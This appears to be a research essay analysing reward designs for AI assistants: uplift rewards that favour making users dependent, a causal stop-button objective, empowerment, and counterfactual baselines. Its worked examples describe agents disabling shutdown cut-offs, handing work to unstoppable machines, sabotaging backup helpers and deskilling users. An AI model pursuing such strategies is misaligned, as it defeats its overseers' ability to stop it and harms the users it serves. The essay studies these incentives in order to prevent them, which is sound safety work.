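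The assistant could discourage users from trying to fix a fault themselves by describing it as subtle and suggesting that they leave it alone. Sometimes this is good advice, but users who doubt themselves seem to hand over more work. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on fractions in which participants with more confidence in their own ability requested fewer complete answers and did better on a later unaided test. This correlation doesn't prove that lowering someone's confidence would make them more dependent.

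An assistant can also answer before the user has tried. For example, a programming tool that completes each line as the user starts typing it leaves them little time to think for themselves, however good its explanations are.

Finally, the assistant could steer the user away from other help. Suppose the user would succeed alone with probability 0.5, and a colleague could independently solve the problem with probability 0.6. Without the assistant, the two would succeed with probability 0.8, so the assistant's uplift is only 0.1. If the user gets out of the habit of asking the colleague, the uplift in later sessions rises to 0.4, even though the user's skill hasn't changed.

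A designer could try to prevent some of this behaviour with a rule against brief or fast answers, but the rule would make the assistant worse for people who only want the job done.

### How quickly unaided performance changes

How much reward an assistant could earn this way depends on how easily people's unaided performance changes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised with a chatbot based on GPT-5, which had the solutions in its prompt, while a control group practised without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave both groups the same three test problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so the skip rate measures persistence. In the table, d is the difference between the groups' solve rates, in standard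 deviations.

| Trial | Participants analysed | Solve rate after AI use | Solve rate in control group | d | Skip rates (AI, control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | −0.45 | 0.20, 0.11 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.20 | 0.10, 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | −0.42 | 0.08, 0.01 |

The first trial probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group. The second trial used an unaided pretest instead. The effect fell by more than half, and the difference in skip rates was no longer statistically significant.

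The second trial also suggests that the kind of help matters. Participants who said they mainly used the chatbot to get answers solved 65% of the test problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76% and the control group solved 77%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so these groups may have differed in other ways, although their pretest scores were similar.

Other trials found similar results, with exceptions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. A standard GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. By contrast, in Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided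 scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among participants who used the assistant to explain concepts.

Software developers may be affected too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Shen and Tamkin gave 52 developers a learning task. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later unaided assessment (d = 0.738), and the lowest scores were among those who delegated to the AI.

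Improving more slowly can have the same effect on uplift as losing skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people arranged six objects in the order implied by a set of clues. In the middle phase, some participants could pay points for AI to reveal the position of an object. Everyone worked alone before and afterwards. Speed, in correctly placed objects per minute, rose least for participants who paid a low price for AI (1.32), compared with 1.66 for those who paid a high price and 1.95 for those without AI. The evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test), and final accuracy was about the same in every group.

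Wu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of each person's underlying ability. Participants who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more. Once the model accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. If that relationship is causal, an assistant harms users' learning more by answering early than by answering often.

Evidence from ordinary work is thinner. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors' detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients seen before and after the introduction differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of detection did not significantly decline. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*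 (2026) describes another study in which accuracy on new items, measured immediately after AI use, fell over several weeks. That study had no comparison group without AI, so the cause of the decline is unclear.

### Feedback and rewards for users

Maier and colleagues tested two ways to stop people from letting an AI assistant do their practice for them. The 704 participants solved ten fraction problems and then took a test of six more without help. The assistant gave only guidance unless a participant explicitly asked for the answer. Some participants received feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others received points for doing more of the work themselves: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 after requesting an intermediate result, and 1 after requesting the complete answer. Another group received both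 feedback and points, and a control group had no AI.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would request a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results passed preregistered one-sided tests, but the intervals are also consistent with very small effects. The points had no significant effect on either outcome. They reduced overall use of the assistant, but people may have cut back on useful guidance as well as answers.

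Access to the plain assistant alone did no detectable harm. The average test score was 0.65 without AI and 0.62 with the plain assistant, a difference well within chance. Feedback brought the average up to 0.67, roughly the control group's level. Maier and colleagues suggest that copying was less common because participants had to make an explicit request. Fewer than 40% of participants with the plain assistant asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in the second trial by Liu and colleagues used the chatbot mainly for answers.

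Incentives for users can work in other settings. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), two incentive schemes reduced how often people accepted an AI's suggestion without attempting the problem. Where the person and the AI were equally good, this rate fell from 0.485 to 0.177 under one scheme and to 0.324 under the other. But a fixed bonus for effort also led some participants to game the scheme by putting in extra effort that didn't improve their results.

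An assistant optimised for uplift across sessions would have a reason to avoid all of these measures. If feedback raises a user's unaided success by 0.05, it lowers the assistant's uplift by 0.05 on every later problem, unless assisted success rises too.

### Skill loss without an incentive

None of these experiments shows an assistant weakening users because it gains by doing so. The "AI" in the puzzle experiment was a button that revealed a correct position. The chatbot in the trials by Liu and colleagues was an already trained model following a prompt, and nothing rewarded it when participants later failed. If people who use a commercial assistant become less skilled, that alone is not evidence that its developer trained it on uplift.

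Theoretical models also predict lasting skill loss even when the AI has no incentive to weaken the user's ability. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), using AI reduces skill and lower skill encourages more use, so the same population can settle into either low or high adoption. In the model, preserving enough practice during AI-assisted work leaves only one possible outcome.

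The experiments support two assumptions in the two-session example: unaided performance can change within a short session, and the change seems to depend on the kind of help, which training can influence. But the example exaggerates the effect. Its two users differ by 0.5, whereas the groups in the second fractions trial differed by 0.06. A gap that small could still matter for an assistant that earns the difference on hundreds of later problems, if the gap lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use, so their results don't show whether it does.

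### Tutors rewarded for learning

Some researchers have trained tutors on *learning gain*, which is nearly the opposite of uplift. It is the student's unaided success after a lesson minus their unaided success before it. In the two-session example, the assistant that teaches produces a gain of 0.3, and the one that does the work produces a loss of 0.2.

The details of the test matter a lot. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor a student simulated by another language model. They rewarded the tutor if the student could solve the same problem afterwards, while still able to read the conversation. With no penalty for giving away solutions, the tutor gave them away in 89.5% of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. With the largest penalty in one series of runs,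 the tutor gave them away in 5.4% of conversations, and the success rate rose by 21.2 points.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that copying would no longer help. The student attempts a new version of the problem with the tutor's words hidden, so it sees only what it wrote itself. They estimate the student's initial ability from 16 attempts made before the conversation. They also penalise the tutor if a judge model detects that the tutor made an error or handed over the solution.

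They point out that the tutor cannot lower its own baseline, because the first measurement comes before the tutor has done anything. The student is also a fixed model that remembers nothing between conversations, so the tutor can't weaken it for later conversations.

This removes the incentive to weaken the student, but it isn't enough to make the tutor teach. When Macina and colleagues removed the penalty from a small version of the tutor, it handed over solutions in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, while the learning gain hardly changed (0.23 compared with 0.25). Handing over the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. These figures come from one training run per version.

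Their largest tutor's requests for students to work independently also fell to 0.0% of its teaching moves, which Macina and colleagues attribute to the length of the task. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but the reward covers only one. Scoring one session at a time therefore removes both an incentive to make the student dependent and an incentive to prepare the student to work without the tutor.

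Extending the reward over a whole course would bring back the second motive, but could create new problems with real students, who remember and forget. Suppose a student improves from 0.5 to 0.8 in each lesson and forgets everything before the next one. A tutor rewarded for the gain in each lesson would earn 0.3 every time, but only once if the student remembered the first lesson, so the reward would favour cramming.

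Applying Macina and colleagues' formula in this way would add another loophole. The formula divides an improvement by the room for improvement but doesn't adjust a decline. If we ignore its discount for long conversations, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and a fall back to 0.5 loses only 0.3. A tutor that taught something, confused the student and then taught it again would earn 0.9 instead of 0.6. This can't happen in their experiment, because every conversation begins with the same student.

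Few results involve real learners. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trains a tutor to elicit a correct answer in the student's next reply, but a separate model predicts that reply. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews a five-month deployment in high schools that combined a language-model tutor with reinforcement learning to choose practice problems. Students whose practice adapted to their performance did better on an unaided final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. This result is encouraging, although the system used signals from practice to choose problems, and the exam came only at the end.

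### Assistants already in use

No published account appears to describe a deployed general-purpose assistant trained on uplift. One reason may be that developers lack the data. Fan argues that usage records show what people ask for and receive, but not what they could do by themselves. None of the studies of general-purpose assistants in her review connects a person's conversations to that person's later unaided ability on a large scale.

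Commercial recommendation systems do use uplift in another sense. The reward in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) is a weighted sum of the increases in engagement, revenue and a retention-related measure, compared with showing a standard selection. The baseline is a different display, so it does not involve the user's skill.

A developer could create a similar incentive without calculating any baseline, by rewarding an assistant when people keep using it. In the two-session example, the user who learned less would give up 0.6 of a success per session by leaving, and the user who learned more would give up only 0.1. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models lost skill as a disadvantage of leaving that grows the longer somebody has used AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues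 (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. They found that 74 considered themselves dependent, and some participants wrote that their abilities were fading, though the questionnaire did not test those abilities. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that relationships with assistants should preserve autonomy and not rest on unwarranted material dependence. A reward for continued use would work against that aim whenever users stay because they can no longer manage alone.

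## When the objective requires a human to be the cause

A designer who doesn't want an agent to compete for credit could write an objective in which a human's wish, not the agent's act, makes the difference. *Stop button*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes one such objective for switching an agent off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it will usually achieve less once it stops. But rewarding it for stopping gives it a reason to press its own stop button or frighten somebody into pressing it. The proposed objective is meant to remove both incentives by rewarding the agent when human wishes determine whether it stops.

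### The causal stop button

Let B = 1 if the stop button is pressed and the agent shuts down, and let V measure the agent's success at the goal its designer originally gave it. The proposed objective is B_s + V_f, where B_s is the value of B in an imagined case where a human tries to press the button, and V_f is the value of V in an imagined case where no human tries.

To calculate these terms, the agent needs a causal model with a variable for whether a human wants to press the button. It intervenes to set that variable each way and simulates the results. In training, the developer would run the agent in both kinds of simulation and reward it for stopping in one and for V in the other.

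The following example is original. Suppose V is 1 if the agent keeps working and 0 if it stops, and a human who tries to press the button succeeds 95% of the time.

| What the agent does | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.95 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Blocks the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Watches for attempts and helps them succeed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

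Blocking the button gains the agent nothing in V_f, where no human wants to press it, and loses all of B_s. Pressing the button itself destroys V_f and adds little to B_s, where the human was going to press it anyway. Manipulating people doesn't help either, because both calculations hold people's wishes fixed. The post compares this agent to one that is always 50% sure it should stop and treats people's wishes as evidence about whether it should.

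The author concedes that the agent would go to great lengths to monitor people, because spotting an attempt early makes B_s more certain. It would also want to keep people alive so that they could express a wish to stop it, possibly in conditions worse than death. Because it ignores its own influence on their wishes, it has no reason to behave well to avoid being stopped, so any reason to please people would have to come from V.

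### Automatic cut-offs

A more serious weakness involves stops that no human wants. If the button can be pressed by accident or by something other than a human, V_f falls, so the agent gains by preventing such presses. In one of the post's scenarios, hostile aliens try to press the button, and the agent keeps both terms high by guarding it while still watching for humans who want to use it. The agent has the same incentive to stop safety equipment from pressing the button, which seems more harmful than keeping aliens away from it.

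Suppose an automatic cut-off presses the button if it detects a dangerous fault. It fires with probability 0.1, regardless of what anyone wants. The cut-off is a backup cause of stopping if a human tries to stop the agent, but it just interrupts the work if nobody does. These calculations are also original.

| What the agent does | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cut-off alone | 0.955 | 0.90 | 1.855 |
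| Disables the cut-off | 0.95 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Gives its work to a second machine without a button | 0.955 | 1 | 1.955 |

In the first two rows, the total equals 1 plus the difference that a human attempt makes to the probability of stopping. The agent is in effect maximising a difference reward, with the human as the contributor and the cut-off as the backup. Disabling the cut-off therefore raises the total by the probability that both would have worked, 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, just as the gain was pq under the but-for reward.

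An agent that maximised V alone would gain slightly more, 0.10, by disabling the cut-off. So the causal objective doesn't create this incentive, but it hardly reduces it, even though it removes the incentive to obstruct humans. A developer who tested only whether the agent let people press the button would miss the incentive to disable the cut-off.

The author expects the incentive to be weak because non-human presses are presumably much rarer than human ones. That is reasonable for accidental presses, but engineers build cut-offs to fire when nobody can act, such as when a train driver faints.

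If V counted the damage that the cut-off prevents, the agent might keep the cut-off. Suppose 8 of the 10 percentage points are real emergencies, in which carrying on would make V −2, and the other 2 are false alarms. Disabling the cut-off would then change V_f by −0.16 + 0.02 = −0.14. But a stop mechanism is most useful when V is wrong, and the post describes V as the designer's original "unsafe utility function".

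The last row of the table is worse for the human. Once a second machine is doing the work, neither the cut-off nor an accident can reduce V_f, and the agent can still let people stop it. If they do, the original agent shuts down but the work continues. The author concedes that the proposal is "not stable under delegation" and gives an example in which people stop an agent but its drones go on to kill everyone. The author rates both terms as high in that scenario and suggests adding a term that measures the agent's impact if the button is pressed, but doesn't work out the details.

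### Objections in the comments

In the comments below the post, So8res first imagines an agent that starts preparing to kill everyone and locks away its button when people object. The agent reasons that its own behaviour made them want to stop it, so this is not the imagined case in which an intervention made them want to. The post's author replies that if people already want to press the button, setting the variable to "want to press" changes nothing. Simulations in which the agent locks the button away would therefore give a low B_s, and training would discourage locking it away.

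So8res then pointed out that the agent has a strong reason to find out which case it is in, and could do so by frightening people. If they still did not try to stop it, it would know that an intervention was preventing them. The post had suggested running some simulations with ordinary human reactions before intervening, which would make this test worthwhile. The author called that suggestion a mistake and said the interventions should apply throughout, so that the agent's behaviour never affects what the simulated people want.

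Timing caused another problem: if people's wishes could change later, an agent that expected the later wish to decide its objective would have a reason to resist being stopped in the meantime. The author proposed counting a simulation under B_s if a human ever tries to press the button in it, and under V_f only if nobody ever does. So8res eventually agreed that an agent which assumes it can't affect people's wishes to stop it sees no reason to deceive them about its purposes. He called this a worthwhile observation but still didn't expect it to lead to a satisfying solution.

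The assumption is false, though, and somebody could exploit it. The author gives the example of offering the agent a $100,000 bet that it could do something very unsafe without anyone shutting it down. An agent that thought its behaviour had no effect on the chance of a shutdown might accept.

Another commenter argues that if V can be much larger than B, the agent will disable anything that might stop it before it is sure people want it to stop. This applies to cut-offs. Suppose V is worth v if the agent keeps working, and the agent initially gives the two cases equal weight. It should then stop only once the probability that a human wants it to stop exceeds v/(1 + v). This threshold is 50% when v = 1 and 99% when v = 99. The author agrees that the designer would have to balance the two terms against how bad each kind of mistake would be.

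A third commenter expects the agent to destroy the button once it is confident that nobody wants to use it. The author accepts that this could happen if training simulations were long enough to include the agent's whole plan. At that point B_s no longer affects the agent's decision, and destroying the button still protects V_f from accidents and cut-offs.

In a later post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, the same author concedes that So8res had identified a serious problem for uses beyond the stop button. The example is an agent that plans food for a meetup. In each simulation, the developer secretly picks a food, makes the simulated people say they want it, and rewards the agent for providing it. The agent learns to follow what people say because their comments are evidence about which food was picked.

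Real people react to suggestions, and they might object to meat several times in a row just after the agent proposes it. Suppose that in training such an objection follows a suggestion by coincidence 5% of the time. Five coincidences in a row would then occur about once in 3 million sequences, so the agent would lose almost no training reward by treating such a run as proof that people were reacting to it. But comments it had caused would give it no information about a secretly selected food, so it would have no reason to respect them. The author still thinks the stop button can avoid this problem, because the agent should shut down at the first sign that people want it to, before it sees many reactions.

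### Increasing one person's influence

A stop button gives people control over a single decision. Other proposals reward an agent for increasing a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much that person's actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and their later state, where mutual information is how much the actions tell us about the state. The mutual information is 2 bits if four equally likely moves take the person to four different squares, and 0 if they are locked in and every move leaves them on the same square. The main attraction of this approach is that the agent doesn't need to know the person's goals.

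In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to other people when an assistant empowers one user. They built small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. The user and bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal, and in some versions they had to touch a key first. One person's success didn't reduce the other's reward, and both could stand on the same goal square. The simulated people followed fixed route-planning rules, while the assistant learned by trial and error without knowing their goals.

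The researchers estimated the user's empowerment by simulating random moves. They also trained assistants on three simpler measures of the user's options, namely the variance of the squares where the user might end up, the number of those squares, and their entropy. They tested four versions of the environment:

- The assistant could push and pull boxes next to it.
- It could only push them.
- It had no body and could move any box.
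- It could also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

In all four versions, every measure led the assistant to reduce the bystander's empowerment. In the first version, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way. In the last version, it used the freeze action more often as training went on, although its reward included no term for the bystander.

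Yang and colleagues then changed the positions of the keys and goals in the first version to make 110 layouts. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The other four had a goal in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from blocking the hallway with the box. But every layout had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, including a narrow hallway and a user trapped in a corner, so the result doesn't estimate how often disempowerment would happen elsewhere. Yang and colleagues say it requires some kind of bottleneck.

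Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that empowered only the user.

The bystander in these experiments wasn't a backup cause of the user's success, but empowerment can penalise backups too. As an original example, suppose the user's four moves lead to four different squares, but a colleague takes the user to the exit with probability 0.8, whichever move the user chooses. The user's move then affects the result only 20% of the time, so the mutual information between the move and the final square falls from 2 bits to 0.4. Even if the user wants to reach the exit, which the colleague makes much more likely, the assistant would gain 1.6 bits by keeping the colleague away. An assistant trained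 to increase the number of squares the user might reach would instead gain by letting the colleague help, because the exit adds a fifth square. An assistant trained to increase the entropy of the final square would also exclude the colleague, whose help lowers that entropy from 2 bits to about 1.1.

Some proposals limit the kind of influence the agent should increase. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) suggest giving AI models the overriding objective of empowering designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. Harms's series on the idea, introduced by *0. CAST*, describes a corrigible agent as one that robustly acts to empower its principal to freely fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions. The word "freely" excludes an agent that secretly controls the principal's choices.

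On this description, other sources of correction need not lower the score. If an independent auditor fixes a flaw first, the principal can still fix the others as well as before. But if a designer measured power by how much the corrections depended on the principal's wishes, the auditor would lower the score in the same way as the automatic cut-off. Harms proposes a formal measure but writes that it almost certainly doesn't capture what he means by corrigibility.

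The agent's incentive to disable a cut-off may also depend on who installed it. If the principal did, disabling it would reduce the principal's power, because it is one of the principal's ways to correct the agent. But a cut-off that a regulator installed against the principal's wishes could stop the principal from using the agent as intended. An agent whose only objective was to empower the principal might have a reason to help remove it.

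## Repairing the baseline the agent is compared with

Under a but-for reward, an agent gains by disabling its backup because the evaluator then compares its result with a worse baseline. The most direct repair is to use a baseline the agent can't lower. So far, the evaluator has imagined that the agent never made its final attempt, but has kept everything else the agent did, including any sabotage. The evaluator could instead imagine that the agent was never there. In the bug example, this means asking whether the script would have worked by evening if the user had never opened the assistant. Nobody would have deleted the log file or locked the user out, so the user would have fixed the bug with probability 0.8.

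The table below applies this *whole-behaviour baseline* to the standard example. The calculations are again original. The signed difference is a difference reward and all-or-nothing credit is a but-for reward, both using this baseline. In the last row, the backup is a colleague, and the agent passes on the helpful note from the earlier example.

| What the agent does before its attempt | Success rate | Baseline | Signed difference | All-or-nothing credit |
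|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the backup alone | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Disables the backup outright | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Disables the backup conditionally | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Passes on the note | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Disabling the backup outright lowers the agent's reward by 0.08 under the signed difference, exactly as much as it lowers the success rate. Conditional disabling used to add 0.80 to the reward but now adds nothing, because the device doesn't exist in the imagined case. Passing on the note used to halve the reward and now slightly increases it.

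Because the baseline is 0.80 in every row, the signed difference gives the agent the same reasons to disable the backup or leave it alone as an outcome reward would, but the client still doesn't pay for results that would have happened anyway. If the evaluator scores only the tasks the agent takes on, the agent still prefers the harder task considered earlier, which is worth 0.45 to it. Disabling the backup no longer makes the standard task more attractive.

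### Counting losses as well as gains

All-or-nothing credit is 0.18 whether or not the agent disables the backup, so the agent is indifferent. The two rewards differ in the 8% of cases where only the backup would have worked. Disabling the backup in those cases turns a success into a failure, so the signed difference is −1. All-or-nothing credit is 0 in those cases whether or not the agent disables the backup.

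An indifferent agent may disable the backup for a trivial advantage. For example, an assistant might delete the user's log file because its own fix runs slightly more reliably with more free disk space. Under the signed difference, it would delete the file only if that advantage were worth more than 0.08.

Richens, Beard and Thompson define separate measures of benefit and harm in *Counterfactual harm* that help explain the difference. Both measures compare how well off a person is with how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken some default action. Any improvement counts as benefit and any loss as harm. They prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the change in expected utility. In the standard example, if the default is for the agent to be absent, the benefit is 0.18 whether or not the agent disables the backup. Disabling it raises the harm from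 0 to 0.08, but all-or-nothing credit counts only the benefit.

In a medical example from Richens and colleagues, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. They calculate that the first causes no harm and the second causes harm of 0.1, because one patient in ten dies who would have lived without treatment. Each treatment raises survival by 0.3, so the benefits before subtracting harm must be 0.3 and 0.4. A doctor who received all-or-nothing credit for each life saved would therefore prefer the treatment that kills some patients, rather than being indifferent between the two.

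The signed difference is the same for both treatments, although Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour the harmless one. To express that preference, they subtract an extra penalty of λ times the harm. With this penalty, disabling the backup in the standard example would lower the agent's reward by 0.08(1 + λ). If λ = 4, the agent would have to gain more than 0.40 in some other way to make sabotage worthwhile.

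The plain signed difference is easier to measure because its average depends only on two success rates, which a developer could estimate by randomly giving the assistant to some users and not others. Harm and all-or-nothing credit depend on what would happen to the same user both with and without the assistant, and nobody can observe both. For example, if an agent that has disabled its backup has a success rate of 0.90 and a baseline of 0.80, its average all-or-nothing credit could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20.

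Like an outcome reward, the signed difference fails to penalize the assistant for disabling the user if the user can fix only bugs that the assistant can fix too.

### Charging for every act

An evaluator can get the same result as with a whole-behaviour baseline by removing one act at a time, as long as it scores every act, including the sabotage, by the signed difference the act makes to the chance of success. Before the agent does anything, that chance is 0.8. If the agent disabled the backup and then did nothing, the chance would be 0, so disabling the backup scores −0.8. The agent's attempt then raises the chance from 0 to 0.9 and scores 0.9, for a total of 0.10.

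Conditional disabling also loses the agent 0.8 at first, because the device would fire if the agent then did nothing. The attempt raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.98, so the total is 0.18. With any number of acts, the intermediate values cancel, so the total is the final chance of success minus the starting one.

This works only if the evaluator values each act as though the agent would do nothing afterwards. If it instead values disabling the backup as though the attempt will follow, the penalty is only 0.08, because the chance of success falls from 0.98 to 0.90. The attempt still earns 0.90, for a total of 0.82, so the agent again gains by sabotage. A designer could easily make this mistake, since 0.08 is the actual drop in the chance of success.

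Applying the penalty act by act gives a learning system quicker feedback, because the penalty arrives with the sabotage instead of after the task. It could deter even a system trained only on immediate rewards. But the evaluator has to notice each act, whereas a whole-behaviour baseline doesn't require a list of what the agent did. If the evaluator misses the sabotage, the agent receives 0.90 for its attempt and no penalty for disabling the backup.

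### Wonderful life utility

Research on teams of learning agents used a similar idea well before the recent work on AI incentives. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, consider a data network with a separate agent at each router. If each agent sends its packets along the route with the lowest cost for those packets, it ignores the congestion it causes for others, and the whole network can perform worse. Wolpert and Tumer wanted to give each agent its own utility that would lead it to reduce the total cost.

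The solution in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* is the *wonderful life utility*, G(ζ) − G(CL(ζ)). ζ describes the state of every agent at every time, G scores the whole system, and CL replaces some of the entries in ζ with a fixed value, which the paper sets to zero. The replaced entries are the agent's *effect set*, meaning everything that would change if the agent's state at the time of its decision changed. The paper describes this as loosely like comparing the world with one where the agent "had never existed". The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, about a man who sees such a world.

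Wolpert and Tumer prove that these utilities make the system *factored*, meaning that a change in one agent's state increases that agent's utility if and only if it also increases G. Everything the agent can affect has a fixed value in the second term, so that term can't depend on what the agent does. Any change the agent makes therefore alters its utility by exactly as much as it alters G. The system is factored whatever fixed value the designer chooses. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states more generally that the designer can subtract any quantity that depends only on the other agents' moves.

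In the standard example, an agent that can reach the backup has it in its effect set. If the evaluator sets both the attempt and the backup to zero, the baseline is 0, and the agent expects a reward of 0.98 for leaving the backup alone and 0.90 for disabling it. If the evaluator sets the attempt to zero but restores the backup to its original working condition, the agent expects 0.18 and 0.10. The agent loses 0.08 by sabotage either way, but the second baseline saves the client money. If the evaluator resets only the attempt and keeps the backup as the agent left it, the result is the original but-for reward, and the incentive to disable the backup returns.

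The evaluator doesn't have to work out what would really have happened, because the altered history, as Wolpert and Tumer emphasise, is fictional and need not obey the laws of the system. But it must know what the agent can affect, and this may be just as hard. In their routing experiments, they used an estimate of the effect set that they describe as rather poor. It left out effects that pass through other agents' learning and through other routers' observations of the network. The method still worked well, and costs per packet were up to 32% higher with an ideal version of ordinary shortest-path routing.

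Wolpert and Tumer also suggest leaving out minor effects when this makes the utility easier to learn from. That seems reasonable for routers that only choose where to send packets, but a more capable agent might exploit whatever the evaluator left out. In the earlier example, one model increases its own credit by editing another's notes. This sabotage works by changing the other model's memory, which is much like the learning effects that Wolpert and Tumer ignored.

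### Path-specific objectives

A designer could also leave effects that pass through the backup out of the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for parts of the environment they call *delicate*, where a reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be one example. Their method calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action, but counts the agent's effects by every other route. The agent's decision then can't affect the reward through the delicate part, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

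In an example that demonstrates the method, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but somebody is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

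The designer can set the delicate part's value by simulating a trusted default policy, by using a rule for how that part normally changes, or by freezing it at an earlier value. The last option includes Everitt and colleagues' earlier proposal for recommendation systems. The chosen value must not depend on the agent's action, a condition similar to the one in Wolpert and Tumer's theorem.

In the standard example, disabling the backup affects a but-for reward through both the imagined outcome and the actual one. A whole-behaviour baseline removes only the effect through the imagined outcome. A path-specific objective that treats the backup as delicate removes both effects, because it also calculates the actual outcome as if the backup were intact. The agent's score is then 0.98, or 0.18 after subtracting the baseline, whether or not it disables the backup.

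The agent is therefore indifferent, as it was under all-or-nothing credit. A designer may want this indifference for political beliefs, where any deliberate influence could be objectionable. But most designers would rather have a working backup than a broken one, so keeping the 0.08 penalty seems better.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. They compare stability to making a user type "Delete my_repo" to delete a set of files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop somebody who wants to delete them. A backup on a separate, locked machine is probably stable, but a user's debugging tools probably aren't if they share libraries with the assistant's tools.

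In their experiment with a simulated recommendation system, the environment wasn't stable because users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of recommendations, and each added less than 15% to the training time. But even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster by showing users the same topics more often.

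Farquhar and colleagues also tested an earlier method that regularly moves each system to a different set of users, so that it is less likely to benefit from the changes it has made. A developer might rotate assistants in the same way to remove their incentive to make users dependent. In the experiment, rotation slowed the change in users' preferences at first but eventually increased it, because the recommendations became more accurate.

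### Removing an incentive does not protect the variable

Armstrong and Gorman, who criticize this approach, argue that an agent might keep manipulating people as if the designer had never changed its reward. They give the example of a mobile game that makes money when players buy items. The system matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive mace. The player loses, comes to overrate the mace, learns something about how to use one, and then buys one.

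To stop the system from misleading players, the designer rewards it for the purchases that each player would have made with their original opinion of the items. But in the system's data, players who learn to use the mace always come to overrate it too, so the data don't show which change led to the purchase. The system may attribute every purchase to what players learned, since this fits the data perfectly. It would then predict that players would have bought the mace even with their original opinions, and keep choosing the same opponents.

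The same problem can affect an estimated baseline. As an original example, suppose a developer wants to compare users with people who have never used the assistant but can't find any, so the developer predicts each user's unaided success from how often they ask for help. In the two-session example, the user who gets out of practice asks more often, so the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the assistant's measured uplift rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The developer intended a whole-behaviour baseline, but the assistant can still lower the estimate. A prediction based only on records from before the user first opened the assistant would avoid this.

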